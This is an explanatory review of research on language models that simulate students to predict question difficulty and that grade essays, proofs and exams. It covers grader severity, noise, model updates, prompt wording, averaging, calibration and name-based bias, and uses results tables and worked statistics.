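The role barely changed how well the models answered. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT mathematics questions right with no role and 91.4% as a weak student. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 72.7% to 75.0%. Accuracy fell for weak students in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and test, which is little support for Li and colleagues' claim that accuracy generally moved in the expected direction.

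They compared the model's difficulty estimates with the real results using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the questions in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Model | Medical exam | SAT mathematics | Average of four tests | Average after combining all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
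| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Some ability helps, since the weakest models were close to useless. Above that level, more capable models did not do consistently better. GPT-5 had the best result of all 21 models on the medical exam and one of the worst on SAT mathematics.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". For 70.4% of the hardest third of the medical questions, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. A model that almost never fails has few mistakes from which to learn which questions are hard. The models also underestimated the difficulty of most questions, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

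The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers also found that models rated the questions they got wrong as more difficult only slightly more often than chance. If a model's difficulty estimates hardly reflect its own errors, a shortage of errors can't be the whole reason the estimates are poor.

Averaging the estimates from all the prompts raised the correlation for nearly every model, and GPT-5 gained the most. Li and colleagues interpret the gain as noise cancelling out rather than successful role-play, because any single student role was as likely to worsen the estimates as to improve them. Comparing this average with one from repeated runs of the plain prompt would show whether the roles contributed anything.

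Newer models have the same difficulty playing children. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading questions. The prompt asked the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The pupils averaged 68.7%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models did. Limiting how many statements from the text a model could keep before it answered narrowed the gap, and worked better than describing a child to it.

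### A simulated classroom

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Take Out Your Calculators*. They simulated a whole class and counted how many of the simulated students got each question right, instead of asking for one estimate.

The researchers used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions for grades 4, 8 and 12 from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that the US government gives to a representative sample of students. NAEP publishes the share of students who answered each question correctly and defines the skills expected at its achievement levels. The researchers included these definitions in the prompts.

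For the largest simulated class, the researchers prompted a model 300 times per question: 75 times as a "Below Basic" student, 105 as "Basic", 75 as "Proficient" and 45 as "Advanced". One question asks how many more weeks Kirstin must save $20 a week to buy a $240 flute if she has already saved for three weeks. As a Below Basic fourth-grader, Gemma-2-9B multiplied 20 by 3, got 50, and eventually chose 12 weeks. At the three higher levels, it chose the correct answer, 9. The researchers used the share of simulated students who answered correctly to predict the share of real students who did, and correlated the two across all the questions for a grade.

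They also fitted an item response theory (IRT) model. IRT is a family of statistical models that test designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who happened to answer it. A question that 73% of students get right may be easy, or the students may have been strong. The version used here, named after Georg Rasch, gives each student $n$ an ability $\beta_n$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\delta_i$ on the same scale:

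$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\beta_n - \delta_i}}{1 + e^{\beta_n - \delta_i}}$$

A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. On a question of difficulty 1, the chance is 50% for a student of ability 1, 73% for a student of ability 2 and 12% for a student of ability −1. The software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Acquaye and colleagues estimated one ability for each of the four skill levels, and the estimates rose from Below Basic to Advanced in every model they plotted.

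If the same mix of simulated students answers every question, though, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of wrong answers does. IRT therefore put the questions on a scale here but did not improve their ranking.

The correlations with real students' results were moderate to strong:

| Model | Own accuracy on the questions | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
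| Gemma-3-4b | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Combining three Gemma models raised the figures to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker mathematics make better simulated students. Gemma models beat the more accurate Llama and Qwen models. But within the Gemma 3 and Llama families the more accurate model usually did better, so something else about Gemma may explain its advantage.

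When the researchers asked models directly what percentage of students would get a question right, the correlations were close to zero, at most 0.15 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly, but included the correct answer in the prompt, and got a correlation of 0.55 on SAT mathematics. The advantage of simulating a class over asking directly may therefore be smaller with a better prompt. Simulating a class also did less well on 150 British mathematics questions, with a correlation of 0.31.

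The correlation can be high even when the simulated students are far too good. If every question were 25 points easier for the simulated class than for the real one, the correlation would still be 1. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where models often preserve much of the order of difficulty but underestimate how hard the questions are and give answers that vary too little.

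The simulated students' mistakes also often differed from those of real students. The most common wrong answer in the simulated class matched the most common one among real students for only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Guessing among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time, and some models did no better than that. Acquaye and colleagues use a chance rate of 25%, which counts the correct option as a possible guess. The mismatch is a serious weakness for grading, because giving fair partial credit for "2x + 3 = 14" depends on recognising the error a student made, and these simulations are poor at producing the errors students make.

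### No name, an ID number or many names

Acquaye and colleagues then varied how the prompt identified each student, using only Gemma-2-9b and a class of 50. The students had no identifier in one version, random IDs such as STU000142 in another, the same first name in a third, and a mix of first names in the last. The 48 names came in equal numbers from lists associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men.

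| Identifier | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ID numbers | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One shared name (average over names) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Diverse names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Diverse names raised the correlation by 0.07 to 0.10 compared with no identifier. Part of that difference may come from the prompts' wording, because the prompt without an identifier opens with "You are a {skill level} student", while the others open with the name or ID and leave the skill level to the definition that follows. The prompts with IDs and names differ only in the identifier, and diverse names raised the correlation over IDs by 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02.

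These gains are modest and come from a single small model. When every student in a class had the same name, the choice of name affected the correlation about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 across names. In grade 12, the correlation ranged from 0.48 when every student was named Eun to 0.77 when every student was named Inaaya.

Variety in the prompts, rather than a realistic mix of ethnic groups, could explain most of the figures. Fifty nearly identical prompts are likely to produce many nearly identical answers, and anything that varies the prompts will vary the answers, much as a larger class would. ID numbers have no ethnicity and still helped a little, while a single shared name, which adds no variety within a class, did not. Without identifiers, enlarging the class from 50 to 300 raised the correlations to 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74, so 50 students with different names did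 at least as well as 300 without. Giving each student a different favourite colour would be a simple test of whether variety is enough.

Names did do better than IDs, so variety may not fully explain the results. Acquaye and colleagues don't settle on a cause but list stereotypes as one possibility, since the model might make a student called Latoya miss questions that it lets a student called Molly solve. They published correlations for the names but not average scores, so their results can't confirm or exclude this. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, because it reports that models do not appear to connect a user's name with their internal representations of explicit demographic labels. But that paper studied the people using a model, not students the model was playing.

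Among classes in which every student had the same name, Hispanic names had the highest average correlation with the results for all American students (0.64) and Asian names the lowest (0.60). This does not mean that the simulated Hispanic students scored higher, or that the model portrayed Hispanic students more accurately. The gap is small compared with the variation within groups. For example, Eun and Inaaya, the two extremes in grade 12, are both on the list of Asian women's names.

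In a further test, the researchers compared classes with varied names from one racial group with classes that mixed all four. They used smaller classes so that no name appeared twice. The mixed classes had the highest correlation in every grade:

| Names in the class | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Black | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
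| White | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| All four groups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

In grades 4 and 12, the mixed classes beat the White-named ones by only about 0.02, less than the standard deviation across the simulations. The evidence for mixing is better in grade 8, where the mixed classes lead every other group by at least 0.06. But names from four traditions differ more from one another than names from a single tradition do, so the variety explanation would predict the same result.

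The researchers compared the simulations with the real results separately for girls and boys. The correlations in the three grades were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.74 for girls and 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74 for boys. We would expect such similar figures even if names had no effect, because questions that are hard for girls are mostly hard for boys too. It would be more informative to check whether simulated students with female and male names differ in the same way as real girls and boys on the questions where the real students differ most.

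### Whether a student persona lasts

A simulated pupil used to train teachers has to stay in character, unlike a simulated class that answers one question per prompt. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, could do this when given student profiles describing low, moderate or high levels of behaviour associated with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

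Each simulated student talked about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire as the student, and three language models that had not seen the profile rated the student's behaviour in the latest three turns. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

The students' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but in free conversation the ratings of their behaviour fell by 4.0 points for the high profile and 2.8 for the moderate one. The decline almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the free conversation with fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework.

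As a free conversation moves away from schoolwork, a student has fewer occasions to describe losing a worksheet. The raters could score only what was in the text, so the model may not have lost the character. Either way, a teacher practising with such a student would see less and less of the behaviour in the profile. Only asking the model about its character would not detect this decline.

Moderate profiles were also harder to reproduce than high ones. Across models, prompt wordings and repeated runs, self-ratings averaged 30.2 for the high profile, with a standard deviation of 1.8, and 18.0 for the moderate profile, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The plain instruction "You are a student" produced an average self-rating of 18.2, nearly the same as the moderate ADHD profile, although the raters saw little ADHD behaviour in those students' accounts of their day. Models may therefore make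 assumptions about students even when the prompt doesn't describe them.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues distinguish stability from accuracy, since a simulated student can be stable and still be a caricature. In research summarised by *StudentSim* (2026), teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. Weak validation is not a new problem. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that almost half of the simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019 included no formal validation.

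### What a demographic label adds to a skill level

So far, there is little evidence that a demographic label makes a simulated student more accurate once the prompt states a skill level. Detailed skill descriptions did separate strong from weak students in the simulated classrooms. Using varied names improved the predictions somewhat, but perhaps only because it made the prompts more varied.

When prompts describe both a student's social background and their ability, researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) had models answer SAT mathematics questions as students from different social backgrounds, and found that Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose with the student's socioeconomic status. But one low-income student in the prompts "struggles with basic algebra", and another, from an underfunded school, has below-average mathematics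 skills. A model could produce the same pattern by following those descriptions, without treating poverty as a sign of low ability.

Outside education, models tend to imitate people less accurately when given a group identity. *SimBench* (2025), which compares models' answers with those of real people, found that accuracy fell when models simulated a specific demographic group instead of the general population. The loss was about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and a little over 1 point for groups defined by gender. The benchmark concentrates on questions that groups answer differently, so these losses are probably close to the maximum.

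Describing what students get wrong looks more promising. In *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, Krishnan and Savelka (2026) sorted British students into five types by their answers to mathematics questions. One type can explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but can't work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. A model then estimated how likely each type was to choose each option on a question. A statistical model trained on these estimates and the question's topic explained 69% of the variation in difficulty. An earlier method explained 53%, but on a different, smaller selection of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

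Demographic labels might still help, because real groups of students differ in which questions they find hard, for reasons such as language and what their schools taught. To test whether a model reproduces those differences, researchers would have to prompt it with every combination of label and skill level and compare its answers with those of the real group. NAEP publishes results by demographic group for the questions in the simulated classrooms, so much of the data already exists.

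## How well language models grade when identity is not mentioned

Language models make grading mistakes even when they are given no information about the student, and the identity experiments are hard to interpret without knowing how large those mistakes are.

Sunkavalli (2026) reports the most thorough measurements in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit whose hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 essays at least three times each. Including extra checks, the audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460. Every model scored every essay, except for one that missed the English essays, so no model looks harsh merely because it received weaker work.

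Of these essays, 977 are practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies. The other 1,400 are by American pupils and come from ASAP, a 2012 competition dataset in which two trained raters scored each essay. Neither collection records who the students were, so the audit can't test for demographic bias.

### The same essays, 219 points apart

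On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient and the most severe model differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. These are six of the twelve:

| Grader | Average gap from human marks | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

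A school choosing a grader by its correlation with human marks would see almost no difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because correlation doesn't change when all of a grader's marks shift up or down by the same amount. All twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

The human marks come from websites that correct practice essays, and each essay has only one set of marks, so it is uncertain how far any model was from the right mark. This uncertainty does not affect the differences between the models. The American essays have a better human reference because two trained raters marked them. The raters' average marks differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the averages of the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the models still varied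 8 to 15 times as much as the raters on a matched measure of spread. All eleven models were harsher than the humans on all four sets of American essays.

How severely a model grades also depends on the prompt. Sunkavalli found that changing the English rubric considerably changed the models' order from lenient to severe, while rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order nearly the same.

If one model marks a whole class and is equally harsh to everyone, the ranking of the students does not change, and the harm comes from fixed thresholds. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays even though the human marks would have passed them. An identity effect, by contrast, moves one student relative to another, so a 10-point penalty for one group could be less fair within a class than a 100-point penalty that everyone shares.

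### How much a second marking changes

Sunkavalli divided the variation in the models' Brazilian marks into its sources. The last column converts each variance into a standard deviation:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays or topics that the graders agree on | 60% | 121 |
| Average severity of each grader | 17% | 64 |
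| Graders' different reactions to particular essays or topics | 15% | 61 |
| Repeated scoring by the same grader | 8% | 43 |

In a matched-pair test, the same grader marks the same essay under both labels, so only the last source adds noise. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 61 points (43 times the square root of 2), so a 50-point gap on one essay could easily be chance. Averaging the difference over 977 essays reduces the standard error to about 2 points, so an experiment of that size could detect a 10-point name effect even in a grader that is 189 points too severe.

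Much of this noise comes from the temperature setting. Sunkavalli used 0.7, a typical value, and estimates that it caused between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature to 0 made marks more repeatable but hardly changed their severity.

Even at 0.7, nine of the twelve models passed a conventional threshold for consistency with a single scoring, and the other three passed with two. The models did less well on accuracy. On three of the four sets of American essays, the best model's error was at least as large as the disagreement between the two trained raters.

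Graders can also let a general impression affect every sub-score, which researchers call a halo effect. A fluent essay may receive high marks for its argument because its grammar is good. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models were at least as prone to this as trained raters, but the models and raters scored different essays with different rubrics. When models and humans scored the same traits on the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question of whether models are more prone to the effect than humans as unresolved. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the effect in a test of six cheaper models.

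### When the model changes

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and grading severity changed in all of them. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points harsher from 4.5 to 4.6. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. The smallest change was 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The audit tested the models through one cloud platform, so changes in the platform's software could account for part of these shifts.

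A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would see an apparent drop of 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. A school cannot always keep the old version. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's partway through the audit, so the audit has no Sonnet 4 marks for the English essays.

If researchers in an identity experiment run all the "White student" prompts before a model update and all the "Black student" prompts after it, any change in how severely the model grades will look like racial bias. Alternating the labels and recording the model version prevents this.

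Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

### University essays

A Cambridge-led project tested newer models on work that had counted towards students' degrees. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, covers 761 psychology essays by 125 volunteers at three British universities. The graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about the usual spread of marks and the instructions on how to reason. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

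| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference (out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The models matched the human degree class 44% of the time, weighted by the number of essays. The results may slightly overstate how well the models grade, because the table includes the essays used to choose the prompts.

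*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the models graded better at some universities than others because the range of marks differed. Cambridge had the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. A narrow range makes it easier to assign the right class, since a grader that gave every essay the most common class would often be correct. But it should also make it harder to rank essays correctly, and the models did that best at Cambridge too. The type of work may matter more, since all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework.

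The models compressed marks towards the middle. On average, every model gave essays with a human mark of 75 several points less and essays with a human mark of 50 several points more. Part of this pattern would appear even without compression, because some essays got their 75 from a generous marker, and a second marker, human or machine, would tend to give them less. Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in the Brazilian marks and checked for this problem on the American essays by sorting them by one rater's marks and measuring the gap between the models' marks and the other rater's. Compression remained in two of the four sets, was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth.

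OpRaise's comparison of the spread of marks is stronger evidence. A score of 1.0 means that a model's marks are as spread out as the humans', and the scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Prompts that warned the models about this narrower spread did not eliminate it. It most affects students close to a first or a fail.

The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. These relationships were small but statistically significant, while the same features were almost unrelated to the human marks. Since vocabulary and sentence structure vary with first language and schooling, this pattern could disadvantage some groups of students.

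The models were mostly consistent when they graded the same essay again. When the researchers rescored 100 essays over five days at temperature 0, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed more with one another (QWK above 0.74 for each pair) than the combined models did with the humans (0.33 to 0.61). A student who appealed and got a second AI marking would probably receive the same mark, even if it was wrong.

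Human marks are an imperfect standard too. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of answers in German law, the highest and lowest marks that human reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average. The model grader's average mark was almost exactly equal to the reviewers', although large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average.

Narrower criteria also seem to be easier for models. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 631 German answers in economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with the best model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. But they tried 523 prompt configurations, so the best one's result may be partly due to chance.

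### Worked solutions and the prompt that broke the graders

Language models can grade better when the work has a reference solution. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam that 570 students took, with code questions worth 35 marks. Two people graded each submission independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. The best setup, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, differed from the average of the two graders by 1.64 marks. This comparison favours the model, because an average of two people is steadier than either person alone. When the researchers corrected for this by treating the model as one of three graders, three setups still did better than a human and another three did about as well.

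The researchers then replaced the neutral opening of the prompt with a "strict grader" version. It contained instructions to be harsh and to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Average error rose above 8 marks in 14 of 17 open-weight models, and three of them gave nearly every student zero.

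The harsh tone was not the main cause. One of the three models still gave zeros when "harsh" was changed to "fair" and the other two sentences were kept. In a smaller test, the ban on partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading. The ban contradicts the rubric in the same prompt, which awards marks for individual steps. In hand-checked runs of two other models, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero came with an explanation listing the partial credit they deserved.

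With the strict wording, the leading closed models became harsher but kept grading. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, in machine learning, the strict wording made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had been too generous on that exam, and the added harshness happened to offset this. An instructor who tested the wording only on that exam could have concluded that it improved grading.

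A ban on partial credit means the algebra answer "2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5" gets no marks for solving that equation correctly. The ban would also hide bias, because a grader that gives everyone zero passes every matched-pair test. Researchers who find no identity effect therefore need to check that the grader distinguished good work from bad.

Results on a mathematics exam were worse. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, July 2026) compared marks from six model configurations with human marks for 28 students on seven discrete mathematics questions. The models graded under a strict prompt, which required explicit evidence and complete justification, and a liberal prompt, which allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation. The liberal prompt reduced the average error per question for every model.

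Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on total scores, and its average error fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0. That is still large, because the published figures imply that the best and worst students were only about 30 marks apart. The model's correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, although with 28 students a difference of that size could be chance. Averaged across the questions, no configuration matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers.

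Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after seeing that the strict one marked too harshly, so the liberal prompt's advantage may be smaller on another exam. They also had only one human mark per answer, so they could not measure how much two people would have disagreed. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) used two human graders, who agreed with each other on more than 90% of rubric decisions. o3-mini's agreement with them ranged from 100% on one part of a problem to 33% on another, so an average over a whole exam can hide a question that the model can't grade.

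### Olympiad proofs since 2025

The best model graders no longer inflate scores as much as a well-known early study found. In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had models grade AI-written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Human experts gave one set of solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave the same set 19.5. The newer o4-mini came closer to the experts but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

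Models have since become far better at solving such problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena. Grading has improved more slowly. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested grading on 48 flawed proofs, made by planting errors in correct solutions. Two human experts agreed with a QWK of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. Several models were still generous. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave an average of 1.35 points too many out of 7.

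### What averaging removes

Averaging several marks reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose each of $n$ graders has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each grader has a typical error of 10 marks and the graders' errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging three graders' marks reduces the error to 5.8 marks, and averaging twelve reduces it to 2.9. If the errors correlate at 0.6, averaging three reduces it only to 8.6 and averaging twelve to 8.0, and adding more graders cannot reduce it below 7.7. If all the graders mark too high or too low by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that offset at all.

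Repeated grading by one model is the least useful kind of averaging, because the model's severity and preferences are the same in every run. Ospanov and colleagues found that taking the most common grade from 16 runs raised agreement with the experts by about 5% over a single run. Agreement rose more when the model argued for each possible grade and then judged those arguments over 16 rounds. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK from 0.45 to 0.63, whereas taking the most common grade left it at 0.45.

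Averaging marks from different models helps more, since it also evens out differences in how severely they grade. But the average of all twelve graders in Sunkavalli's audit would still be 88 points below the human marks on the Brazilian essays. On the American essays, where every model was too severe, the average would be too low by about a fifth of the score range. OpRaise also found that combining its three models did not correct the tendency to give marks near the middle of the range.

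Models also share errors on individual pieces of work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors. On essays by learners of English, the four graders agreed more with one another (average QWK 0.38) than with the human marks (0.18). Some of this gap may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters that no model could have known.

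Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance can't reveal a bias that all the models share. If all twelve favour long essays, the breakdown counts the extra marks as agreed differences between essays, together with real differences in quality.

Averaging also fails to remove an identity bias that the models share. If three models each deduct a mark for a certain name, their average will be a mark lower too, and more consistently. If only one of them does, the average falls by a third of a mark. Combining models with opposite biases can work better, and Baumartz and colleagues cite earlier research in which it did. But finding such models requires human marks, or a matched-pair test if the bias concerns identity.

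When MathArena graded the 2026 olympiad, three models scored each proof and reconsidered if their scores differed by more than a set margin. MathArena used the lowest score because models tend to grade proofs too generously. Taking the lowest score would make marks less accurate on the Brazilian essays, which most models graded too harshly.

### Rubrics, calibration and human review

A more detailed rubric helps some kinds of grading and harms others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave older open-weight models either short labels or the full rubric. For a single overall score, the full rubric raised the best model's QWK from 0.53 to 0.60. When the model scored six traits of an essay at once, the full rubric lowered its QWK from 0.32 to 0.24.

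Problem-specific rubrics seem to help models grade proofs. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) improved agreement with human grades by having models derive such rubrics from reference solutions. But the rubrics need careful wording. MathArena's team had to revise most of its model-drafted rubrics because some rejected small variations on valid arguments. The team later found that minor phrasing problems had caused much of the disagreement between models and humans.

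Calibration corrects severity more directly. A school has people score a sample of essays, measures how far the model's scores fall below theirs on average, and adds that difference to every model score. With 100 such essays, Sunkavalli reduced the typical error of the twelve models from 191 points to 160, and 10 essays were enough for most of that gain. For Nova Lite, the share of essays wrongly failed at the 600-point threshold fell from 56% to 10%, but 16% were now wrongly passed. Adding the same number of points to every essay can't fix compression, because strong and weak essays need corrections in opposite directions. It also can't remove an identity bias, because the gap between groups stays the same.

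Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from their two exams. All five did at least as well as a human grader, and the strict wording changed their average error by no more than 0.32 marks. A model trained on local marks may also learn the local markers' prejudices, a risk Williamson describes for trained engines.

Human review can catch errors that the models share, but only if the reviewer looks at the right work and judges it independently. If essays go to a person only when the models disagree, the reviewer never sees the ones that all the models misjudged in the same way. OpRaise's three models gave the same degree class to 56% of essays, so under this rule a person would review only the other 44%. MathArena's team checked every olympiad solution by hand, but the solutions to the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra. For those,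 the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found all the errors, so a mistake that all three missed would have gone through.

A safer arrangement has the human mark first, without seeing the model's mark, and sends large discrepancies to a second person. OpRaise suggests this kind of parallel marking for quality assurance, and Google DeepMind's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using its automatic proof grader to supplement human checking, not replace it. The arrangement saves no time on the first marking, and OpRaise warns that reviewers under pressure may still defer to the model's mark. If the marker and the model both see the student's name and react to it in the same way, their marks will agree and the work won't be sent to a second person.

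## The same work under different names and labels

Software that sends an essay to a model often sends the student's name with it, in the filename or at the top of the page. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, changed only the filenames of documents and measured the effect on the scores three current models gave them. Replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" hardly changed the average score, but it raised the scores of some documents by as much as 0.24 points out of 10 and lowered others by as much as 0.35.

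### Four texts and six filenames

Popov, of Cardiff University, registered the hypotheses before running the experiment, including a prediction that documents from "Chen" would score lower. The experiment used four unpublished texts that Popov had written without AI: an extract from a book, an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, and a short sample answer to an exam question. Popov chose them because they were not very good, which left room for the scores to rise.

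GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text under six filenames. One was "Document", and the other five labeled the text as a document from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The prompt was to score the quality of writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place and with no explanation. Each model scored every text under every filename 152 times, using a new conversation for each score. The 10,944 scores cost about $36 in total.

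The table gives the score under "Chen" minus the score under "Sergey":

| Model | Average gap | 95% confidence interval | Assignment | Book | Chess | Exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.001 | −0.015 to 0.014 | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.050 | −0.085 to −0.016 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.053 | −0.085 to −0.022 | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 |

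The average gap is practically zero for Sol and about a twentieth of a point for the other two. Sonnet gave one of three scores (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies, so its small average gap means that it chose a lower score slightly more often for "Chen" documents, not that each one lost a twentieth of a point. Losing a full point in one scoring out of twenty and nothing in the rest would produce the same average.

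The results for single documents are less reassuring. Popov had not planned this analysis, but with 152 scores per cell, chance variation between runs can't explain gaps of 0.2 or 0.3. Of the two texts closest to student work, both Sonnet and Argon scored the assignment lower and the exam answer higher when they came from "Chen".

### How far the gaps generalise

The confidence intervals for the averages are narrow because they account only for the randomness of scoring these four texts repeatedly, not for the choice of texts. If we treat the four gaps as a sample from a wider range of writing, the average gap for Sonnet or Argon has a standard error of about 0.12, more than twice the gap. So we can't tell from this experiment whether either model would mark "Chen" down across a whole school's essays. Scoring 608 different texts once under each name would have taken the same number of requests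 as scoring four texts 152 times, and cut that standard error to roughly 0.02.

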